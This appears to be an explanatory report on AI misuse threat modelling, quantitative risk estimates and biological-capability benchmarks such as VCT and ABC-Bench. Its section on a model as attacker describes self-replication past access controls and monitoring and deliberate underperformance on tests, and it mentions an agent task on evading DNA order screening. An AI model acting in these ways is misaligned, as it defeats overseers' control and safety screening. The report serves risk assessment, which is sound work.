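| Delivery | It gets the ransomware to the hospitals | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | It uses a weakness to break in | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | It secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
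| Command and control | It directs the software from outside | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | It locks the files and demands payment | 5 | 17.6% |

A model that made weaponisation free would cut the cost of the average attack by about a third, compared with about 3% for installation. A tester with little time should therefore look at weaponisation and reconnaissance before installation.

With only thirteen attacks, though, a single one can distort an average. The last stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 excluding SolarWinds, a large espionage campaign from 2020.

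The effort a stage takes is also a better guide to what slows down an expert than to what stops a beginner. A stage that takes a Google engineer an afternoon may be beyond someone who has never done it. The hospital gang, on the other hand, has ready-made tools, so weaponisation may be less of an obstacle for it than average. It is more likely to struggle to learn about its target and to stay unnoticed once inside. The tester therefore has to adjust the general figures for the attacker in question.

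### What the model is connected to

Whether a model can make a stage of the attack easier depends partly on the tools and access it has. A chatbot could help the gang interpret what it has learned about a hospital's network, while an agent with internet access could gather some of that information itself.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses the deployment environment together with the source of the threat and the capability that would enable the harm. It uses these three factors to set "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control deployment, and in the red zone it should suspend development or deployment.

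The lab applied this to 18 models in seven areas of risk, and none crossed a red line. In biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it said that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling. The three-part analysis helps identify which combinations deserve attention, but someone still has to work through the stages. The lab also tested collusion, in which several AI agents commit fraud together, but assigned it no zone because a model's capabilities alone do not determine how great that risk is.

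### From a bottleneck to a test

Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how much a model eases a bottleneck: how much faster the work goes, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user still needs, and how easily the user can repeat it on other targets. Going through the stages also showed them that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a system. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better at evading detection than at exploiting flaws, so a narrower set of tests could have missed its stronger skill.

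The 2026 edition of the Shanghai lab's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), separates two ways in which a model could contribute to an attack. In "uplift", it helps a person. In "autonomy", it carries out the whole attack. The hospital example needs a question for each:

- **Uplift:** can small teams with the gang's background map a fictional hospital network within a week, and how much better do they do with the model than without it?
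- **Autonomy:** can an agent get from outside a simulated hospital network to a marked file without setting off an alarm?

The lab itself tests uplift mainly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Like other benchmarks, these give only indirect evidence of how much a model would help a person. To test autonomy, the lab built 32 environments that are more realistic than the challenges.

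The alarm in the second question matters because a result from an undefended network is weak evidence of what a model could do against a hospital with a security team. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that models have carried out multistep attacks in practice networks without active defences, but have not yet completed a whole attack on a well-defended target. It draws on tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an older model than GPT-6 Astra, so the finding about well-defended targets may already be out of date.

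Deciding what result would be worrying is harder than writing the question. The Frontier Model Forum mentions three approaches. Testers can set the threshold at human expert performance, on the assumption that a novice whose work with the model is well below that level has not overcome the bottleneck. They can use earlier simulations to learn which scores correlate with success in realistic conditions. Or they can ask experts for a figure and add a safety margin.

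For the gang, a tester might decide that the uplift result is worrying if teams with the model finish in a day what takes other teams a week. The threshold for autonomy should be a success rate well below 50%, because a criminal who can attack many hospitals needs to succeed only occasionally. Both thresholds are judgements, and testers should write them down before seeing any results, or they will be tempted to move them. Zhang compares this to medicine and economics, where researchers often publish their analysis plans in advance.

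A test can omit much of what causing the harm would require. Meta's 2025 framework, which *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reproduces in part, links each catastrophic outcome to a scenario and then to the capabilities that would make it possible. One outcome is the fully automated takeover of a company network that follows best security practice, and an example of a capability linked to it is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges as well as a professional. That capability is a reasonable warning sign, but a model that has it could still fail against a network that people are monitoring.

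### When the model is the attacker

Some threat models concern harm that a model causes without anyone asking it to. The six steps still apply to these, but most of the answers are different.

The attacker's resources are now the model's tools, its permissions and the computers it runs on. Testers examine what the model tends to do when pursuing a task, rather than motive, because there may be no criminal behind the harm, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. The setting may be the developer's own systems rather than a released product.

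The Shanghai lab's tests of self-replication, for example, address the risk that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agent would have to obtain its own weights and software, gain access to another computer, and get the copy running. Human attackers often fail for lack of skill, but the main obstacles for a capable model may be access controls and monitoring, which the developer can strengthen. Testers therefore have to check both whether the model can get around these safeguards and whether it would try.

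Low scores are also less reassuring when the suspected threat is the model itself rather than a criminal gang, because the model might deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore assesses whether developers state and test the assumptions behind their evidence. These might be that no sandbagging has gone unnoticed, or that a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer.

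Developers had made little progress on measures against loss of control. Their median score in the study was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Google DeepMind's framework described its thresholds for misaligned models as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Historical data is also scarce, with no equivalent of thirteen well-documented attacks to learn from.

### How the companies' threat models score

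Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The assessment included "risk modelling", their term for working out step by step how a risk could turn into harm.

In the grade for risk modelling, 40% is for publishing a risk model for every area of risk, with dangerous details removed. Another 40% depends on whether the developer defines its method precisely, feeds red-teaming results back into it, and prioritises the most severe and likely scenarios. The remaining 20% is for review by independent experts.

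Meta came first with 41%, followed by xAI with 31% and Anthropic with 29%. The other nine companies scored below 20%, and Magic and Naver were last with 4%. A developer that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 49%.

The component scores are more informative than the totals. Meta described how it develops threat scenarios from catastrophic outcomes and gave examples. xAI published a five-step account of how someone might use AI to work towards a biological or chemical weapon. The study considers this account the leading example of its kind. But xAI scored only 2% for method, so it ranked second almost entirely because of its scores for publication and outside review.

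These grades measure what a company promises in one document. Stelling and colleagues excluded research papers and system cards because a framework is a continuing commitment, while a paper may describe something that a company did once. As a result, Google DeepMind got 13%, although its own researchers had published the bottleneck study described above. A low grade can therefore mean poor threat modelling or just a short policy. The grades also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the study graded.

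### What a threat model can miss

The obvious danger in threat modelling is missing a route to harm. Testers might conclude that a model cannot help with a biological weapon because it is bad at coming up with new ideas, when it could help in a way they never tested. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this problem and adds two others. An attacker may combine two models, one good at ideas and one good at details, neither of which would show a dangerous capability if tested alone. And a model that shows no dangerous capability today may show one next year with better tools, so a reassuring result should be treated as valid only for a limited time.

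Simulating a large part of the attack is a partial remedy, since testers do not have to know beforehand which stage is the bottleneck, but they still have to choose which attack to simulate. Open-ended red-teaming goes further, because testers look for anything unexpected instead of working from a fixed list of dangers. If they find that the model is unusually good at impersonating a hospital's software supplier, for example, the threat model for ransomware needs another route, with its own stages, bottlenecks and tests.

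No company in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored more than 10% for looking for unknown risks, or for feeding red-teaming results back into its threat models. This may be the cheapest weakness in the companies' frameworks to fix, because many developers already employ red-teamers. Red-teaming will still miss some risks, because red-teamers have limited time and imagination.

Old data is another problem. Google's experts assessed attacks from between 2010 and 2023 and assumed that the attacker had no AI tools. That is a sensible baseline for measuring what AI adds, but it becomes less realistic as attackers adopt AI and defenders respond. Part of the data on misuse came from known hacking groups' use of Google's Gemini, so that part leaves out attackers who went undetected or preferred another company's model. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their collection of attacks to the basket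 of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, and plan to keep updating the collection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also recommends regular updates as attackers find new uses for AI and the balance between attack and defence shifts.

If testers always compare a new model with the tools already available, including last year's models, each release may look harmless while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each made an attack 5% cheaper would together make it about 40% cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline avoids this problem but could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and the Forum regards the choice between a fixed and an updated baseline as unresolved. Testers could report both comparisons, which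 would at least show how much risk had accumulated.

Secrecy makes threat models harder to check. An attacker could learn which problems to solve from a detailed account of what stops people from making a biological weapon, so developers have good reason to withhold one. Stelling and colleagues suggest review by independent experts who take responsibility for their opinions, but no company scored above 50% on this. Zhang proposes a public register in which developers would record their attacker profiles, with sensitive details removed, before the test results are known. Readers could then check that a test fitted the stated attacker, but not whether the developer had chosen the right bottleneck.

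Finally, experts can all be wrong in the same way. The ten experts in the Google study had the same employer and were imagining a colleague at work. They made their first estimates separately, which helps, but could revise them after seeing one another's reasoning or receiving comments. Experts from other backgrounds, such as police investigators or hospital security staff, might have picked different bottlenecks.

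Comparing the experts' account of the threat with a different kind of evidence is a stronger check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack on a network would succeed from start to finish. Multiplying the estimated chances of success at each stage gives 8.4%, while results from a practice network suggest 60%. The paper treats the sevenfold difference as an open question and uses the higher figure in its main calculations.

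## Putting numbers on a threat model

A threat model shows which stages of an attack an AI model could ease. It doesn't show how much more harm would follow, which is what a developer has to weigh against the benefits of a release. To estimate that, analysts put a number on each part of the threat model and multiply:

*expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

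An attack succeeds only if every essential step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step succeeding, given that all the earlier steps did.

### An invented example

Suppose ransomware gangs attack a country's hospitals 50 times a year, and each successful attack costs $2 million. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) To succeed, a gang has to get into the network (probability 0.5), gain administrator rights (0.4), spread to other machines (0.3), avoid the security staff (0.5) and lock the files (0.6). Each probability assumes the earlier steps worked. The product of the five probabilities is 0.018, so 50 attacks yield an average of 0.9 successes a year.

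If the gangs then get an AI model that is good at spreading through networks, the chance of the third step rises to 0.6. They may also attack more often if the model saves them time.

| Case | Chance of success | Attempts per year | Successes per year | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.018 | 50 | 0.9 | $1.8 million |
| AI raises the third step to 0.6 | 0.036 | 50 | 1.8 | $3.6 million |
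| Attempts also rise to 80 | 0.036 | 80 | 2.88 | $5.76 million |

The AI model improved only one of the five steps, but the harm more than tripled. A test of how well the model spreads through networks could have predicted the doubling, but not the extra attempts, because those depend on how the gangs use the time they save.

The third step also had the most room to improve. Doubling any factor doubles the result, but a success rate that is already 60% can't double.

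If the attempts are independent, an average of 0.9 successes a year means the chance of at least one success in a year is about 60% (1 − 0.982^50), not 90%. In the last row of the table, it is about 95%.

The calculation goes wrong if an analyst forgets that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps worked. Suppose half of the hospitals have poor security, and a gang's chances at the first two steps are 0.8 and 0.7 there but 0.2 and 0.1 at the other hospitals. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.2. But a gang gets through both steps at 56% of the weak hospitals and 2% of the strong ones, or 29% overall, because a gang that has got in is probably inside a weak hospital. The second step's probability should therefore be 0.58, which raises the expected number of successes from 0.9 to 1.3. Dependence can also lower the estimate, for instance if a noisy break-in alerts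 the security staff. Such mistakes may partly explain the sevenfold gap between the two estimates in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

The effect of the AI model also depends on how many times the gang can try. A gang that can try the third step three times, with an independent 0.3 chance each time, gets through it 66% of the time (1 minus 0.7 cubed), which is slightly better than a single try with the model. With the model and three tries, it gets through 94% of the time. The model therefore adds a little over 40% to the number of successes for a gang with three tries, instead of doubling it as it does for a gang with one.

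### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, the non-profit that graded developers' safety frameworks, has tried this on realistic attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing emails sent by an amateur to the theft of weapons designs by a leading state's spies. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker. They based the steps of each attack on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", and generally kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

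They began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. For ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, they assumed ten gangs, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance that any one attack succeeds. They put the damage from each successful attack at about $0.8 million. This consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay about $550,000 and the rest pay nothing. The total damage is $102 million a year.

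Few of these inputs are measured directly, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray and colleagues therefore checked their result against actual ransom payments. Scaled up to the whole trade, the gangs in their model would collect about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the total for 2024 at $813 million. The check is rough, but it would have revealed an error by a factor of 100.

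To account for AI, they linked each uncertain quantity to one of two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, or BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They then used the hardest task that a model can solve to estimate each quantity, such as how likely a gang is to get into a firm's network. Some of the links are weak. For example, neither benchmark tests ransom negotiation, so the researchers used Cybench, reasoning that its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the files it is bargaining over.

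No data links benchmark scores to a gang's chances of success, so the researchers collected estimates through structured expert elicitation. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasoning at a workshop, and each made a second, final set of estimates alone. A single scenario required about 50 judgements from each expert, and the process took so long that the panel covered only the ransomware scenario described above. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

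The researchers combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which, with probabilities attached. Here the arrows run from the benchmark scores to the steps, the number of attackers and the damage. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses rather than a single figure. Using one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's estimates together, which matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the rest.

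In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline. Expected harm rose most for phishing by amateurs. A model able to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks raised expected harm further. The main reason for the increase varied by scenario. In one it was more attackers, and in another it was greater damage or a better chance of success. AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts.

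The two exceptions were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average for purely statistical reasons. The lower estimates therefore don't show that AI makes defence contractors safer.

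Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated ones. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times as large. If the humans are right, the figures for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

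The estimates are very uncertain either way. For ransomware attacks on smaller firms, aided by the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' 90% range runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of almost 200. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models also leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, both of which raise the estimates. The "current" AI in these models is far behind GPT-6 Astra, so the results for an AI that solves the hardest tasks are probably the better guide now.

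### Forecasts of an epidemic

Ransomware is common enough that an analyst can compare a model with a year's losses. Forecasts of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people can't be checked this way and depend much more on judgement. The largest set of these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various conditions.

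| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers on the AI capabilities. The safeguards in the last row bring the risk most of the way back to its original level, but they are demanding. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, companies would have to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would have to make suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Several capable models already have open weights, so the 0.4% estimate is for a world with stricter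 controls than today's.

Models have already met the condition in the second row. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched the top team by April 2025, before the study came out. The yearly risk may not now be 1.5%, though, because the experts were imagining a capability they thought was years away. Someone who learns that it arrived early might decide that the world is more dangerous, or that the test was easier than it looked. The estimates also call for caution because the experts considered a test score slightly more alarming than half of non-experts being able to make influenza virus, which is hard to justify.

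The Institute later found its forecasters wrong in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with mid-2025 AI models. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three main tasks, but 5.2% did, slightly fewer than in the group without AI. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, though the groups of forecasters were small.

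After seeing the result, most forecasters either kept their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak or lowered it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. (The second estimate used a slightly broader definition, which also counted an outbreak causing $1 trillion in damage.) They also estimated what the risk would be if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and the median rose to 0.7%.

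Individual forecasts varied widely around that median. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, though they may have converged on a wrong answer.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) builds its forecast from separate estimates, as SaferAI did. The model covers only lone attackers and very small groups, and its six inputs include how many people have the relevant training, how many of those would try in a given year, and how many people would die in an epidemic. Righetti estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help to plan the attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an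 attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% range around the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI.

Eleven reviewers (six experts and five superforecasters) made their own estimates, which showed a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. They made these estimates while assessing Righetti's report, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it seems. Righetti also co-wrote the Institute's 2025 study, so the two sets of forecasts are not fully independent either.

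### False precision

Critics see figures like these as guesses that look like measurements, since multiplying speculative inputs gives a speculative result. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), whose contributors included staff of the AI developer Cohere and academics at Stanford and Princeton, found existing studies of the subject "nascent" and often speculative.

A deeper objection is that the list of scenarios may be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes cases where people can list what might happen but can't give probabilities from cases where they can't even complete the list, and describes the second as typical of frontier AI. SaferAI's nine scenarios can't include an attack that nobody has thought of, however carefully the experts estimate the rest. Murray and colleagues accept this and say that such threats would need a different method.

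Defenders of the numbers reply that a developer who avoids them still makes a judgement about risk, only a vaguer one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a prediction of "significantly" more harm is very hard to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and the damage doesn't rise, its builders know they have to revise it. Two experts who disagree about the total can also go through the model's steps to find where they differ. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites precedents in other industries, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's use of expert estimates to assess the risks of power plants.

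The argument about testing predictions works well for ransomware but poorly for epidemics. If the yearly risk of an epidemic were 0.3%, the chance of a decade without one would be 97%. At 1.5%, it would still be 86%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore barely help us tell which figure was right, and the AI models in question would be long out of date by then. Forecasters can be tested on nearer events, such as the laboratory trial, but so far they have made large errors in both directions.

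The critics are right that no existing risk model can reliably estimate the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe. A developer shouldn't release an AI model because a calculation gave 0.2% instead of 0.4%.

Comparisons between estimates are more reliable than the estimates themselves, because some errors cancel out. If the hospital gangs in the invented example really make 500 attempts a year instead of 50, every figure for harm is ten times too low, but the AI model's help with the third step still doubles the harm. A tester can use such ratios to rank threats and decide which to examine first. The ranking still depends on the estimates that differ between the threats, so SaferAI's comparison of ransomware with espionage, which relies partly on simulated experts, needs more checking than a comparison of two steps within one attack.

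Analysts can also use numbers to find the assumptions that matter most, by changing one input at a time within its plausible range and seeing how much the result changes. One such input in Righetti's model is the share of capable people who would attempt an attack in a given year, which the report puts at less than one in a million. If the true share were ten times higher, the risk would be ten times higher too, and no test of an AI model can measure that share. Laboratory skill is also uncertain, but a trial can reduce that uncertainty, so a tester's money is better spent there.

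How to report the result is still unsettled. The EU's code of practice accepts estimates in numbers, words or both, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to present uncertainty as an open question. Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes a useful addition from risk science, a separate rating of the strength of the knowledge behind an estimate. With this rating, readers could distinguish a 1% based on thousands of incidents from a 1% based on a dozen opinions.

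A developer also needs a limit to compare the estimate with. American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have set few such limits. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies on how well they defined the risk they would accept. All scored below 25%, and many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". OpenAI's framework is more specific and gives $100 billion of damage as one definition of severe harm. Righetti calculates that the extra deaths in the AI scenario would amount to about $100 billion of damage per year, but the 90% range for total deaths is roughly 1,000 to 305,000, so the true figure could easily be above or below OpenAI's threshold.

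## Choosing benchmarks for biological and chemical misuse

A benchmark is worth running if its score is relevant to a step that the threat model treats as an obstacle. For biological weapons, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from planning through design, building and testing to release. Multiple-choice tests cover knowledge of most of these stages. Tests of laboratory reasoning and troubleshooting mainly concern the building stage, where experiments fail for reasons that textbooks often leave out. Newer tests for agents cover the computer work needed to turn a design into physical DNA.

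### The first public tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark came from a consortium led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. It had 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to make. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

Publishing questions about how to make weapons would help someone make one. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one part of it, and removed anything sensitive or export-controlled. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it could help, because the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

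A low WMDP score could therefore offer some reassurance about a model, but today's best models score highly. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research institute Epoch AI looked at how eight developers test for biological risk. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), they called WMDP and another 2024 benchmark, LAB-Bench, "now largely saturated". WMDP scores also reflect general ability. An analysis by Ai2, another research institute, found that they tracked reasoning more closely than safety.

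LAB-Bench, from the non-profit FutureHouse, measures how useful a model is to working biologists. Its multiple-choice questions cover finding facts in papers, reading figures, using databases and handling DNA sequences. ProtocolQA is the part closest to a threat model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as 82 questions built from published laboratory procedures. The question writers changed or removed a step, and the model has to work out from a bad result what needs fixing.

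Models have since overtaken the human baseline on LAB-Bench's questions about planning DNA cloning, which were among its hardest, though the database questions remain difficult. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, built a successor with 1,912 tasks. Most of the multiple-choice options are gone, and a model may have to find the right paper or open a sequence file for itself. In the new cloning tasks it designs the whole procedure, and software checks whether the design would work. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on the original, depending on the model and the type of task. Much of the apparent mastery of LAB-Bench evidently depended on its format. (LABBench2 has only 14 of the cloning tasks, so a single one moves that score by seven points.)

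### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. It has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, as a graduate student would ask a more experienced colleague.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the questions were developed. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six years. Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped the ones they got right. It also left out general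 molecular biology and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

In the usual format, a question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. A random guess has at most a one in 15 chance of being right, compared with one in four on WMDP.

This format understates people's knowledge. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The virologist will get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78 to the sixth power), roughly what the experts in the study scored. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would score 53%. So a model that doubles the experts' score may be only moderately better at judging any one statement.

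The human baseline favoured the virologists in other ways. Virologists specialise in different techniques, so each answered questions only on the methods they said they knew best. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they could also use the internet. They averaged 22.1%. SecureBio then compared each model with each virologist on that person's own questions. OpenAI's o3, which scored 43.8% on the whole test, beat 94% of the virologists. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 81%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat 75%. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, over a year before the test was published, outscored the median expert.

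People took these results seriously because the models were answering questions that non-experts with a search engine had failed to answer, and were outperforming specialists in their own subjects. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* points out that this kind of practical knowledge used to require admission to a laboratory and years of training there, which limited how many people could misuse it.

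SecureBio's explanation makes the result somewhat less impressive. A few virologists agreed on each answer in the key, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying those answers. The models had learned from scattered papers, patents and online forums, which SecureBio likens to having talked to hundreds of specialists. That would make a model a good adviser, but the test measures agreement with a panel. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and it isn't clear which was right. This problem gets worse once a model outscores every available expert, and SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* lists it among the field's pressing challenges.

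In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored higher than every expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), as Gemini 3.1 Pro had before it. SecureBio has also written three text-only companion tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers everyday laboratory methods, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, and World-Class Biology (WCB) asks for written answers that only a handful of specialists would know. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the latest results for open-weight models, including the company's own model, Beam.

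| Test | Questions | Human reference | GPT-5.5 pre-release, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 (279 in the 2026 version) | Experts averaged 22.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2, text-only questions) |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% is above the median expert | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% is above the median expert | 64.7% | 61.0% (Beam) |
| WCB | 96 | 14% is above the average biologist with a PhD | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

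The last two columns are only roughly comparable, because the versions and some settings differ. On VCT, for instance, Reflection AI used only the 107 questions without images, on which experts averaged 21.1%.

Whether VCT is saturated depends on how testers use it. They can still use it to compare models, since even Mythos 5.1, at 58%, gets about two in five questions wrong. But it has been of little use since 2025 for checking whether a model has reached expert level, because every serious new model passes. HPCT is closer to its limit for ranking open-weight models, with the top five within one point of each other.

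The scores in the last column also affect what a developer can conclude, because anyone can now download a model that outscores virologists at troubleshooting. Beam ranked first among 13 open-weight models on HPCT, but Reflection AI rated the model's biological risk as "Limited", partly because comparable models were already available. The Frontier Model Forum associates updating the baseline in this way with risk creep.

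### Agents that use biological software

VCT can't show whether a model could carry out its own advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) predicts that agents will coordinate several biological tools (specialised AI software for tasks such as protein design) across planning, laboratory automation and repeated refinement. That could let more people use difficult techniques.

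*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on three steps in turning a DNA sequence on a computer into physical DNA. In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that would join into a longer one. Screening Evasion tests whether the agent could defeat the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In the third task, the agent writes code for a laboratory robot that moves liquids. Each task has up to ten variants, and software marks the results.

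The human baseline came from biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.33 on Fragment Design, 0.22 on Screening Evasion and 0.20 on the robot task. All eight models did better than the median expert on every task where they gave enough answers to be scored. Two had perfect scores on the robot task. Screening Evasion, the only task with no published method to follow, was the hardest for the models, with a best score of 0.78.

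The experts' scores probably understate their ability. ABC-Bench presents each task as a programming problem, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. Some participants understood the biology but lost marks for faulty code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting future participants use their normal tools.

Refusals interfere with measurement more here than on the question sets. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the purpose of Screening Evasion, although the prompt was written to hide it, and refused every time, so their ability was not measured. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-5.5 often announced a refusal and then gave a partly correct answer. Scoring each refusal as zero would underestimate such a model, and discarding refusals would leave out some of the correct information it provided.

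Fragment Design is close to saturated. In Reflection AI's tests, 11 of 13 open-weight models solved all ten variants at least once in three tries. The best of them on Screening Evasion, Kimi K3, scored 46.2%. That score isn't comparable to the 0.78 above because Reflection AI used a jury of three language models for grading.

*Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* warns that what an agent's result means depends on design choices that testers often leave implicit. For ABC-Bench, these include the scoring, the tools, the time limit and how refusals are treated.

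Other agent tests cover specialised software. SecureBio's ABLE has nine tasks along a protein-design workflow, from planning the work to ranking the finished designs. GPT-5.5 refused so many of them that SecureBio could conclude little. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, asked seven agents to choose suitable tools for given tasks, then observed how they handled two real tools, EVEscape and ESM3. The agents could manage the first interactions, which might lower the expertise a user needs. The researchers recommend testing next whether agents can go beyond choosing and starting a tool to design something with it.

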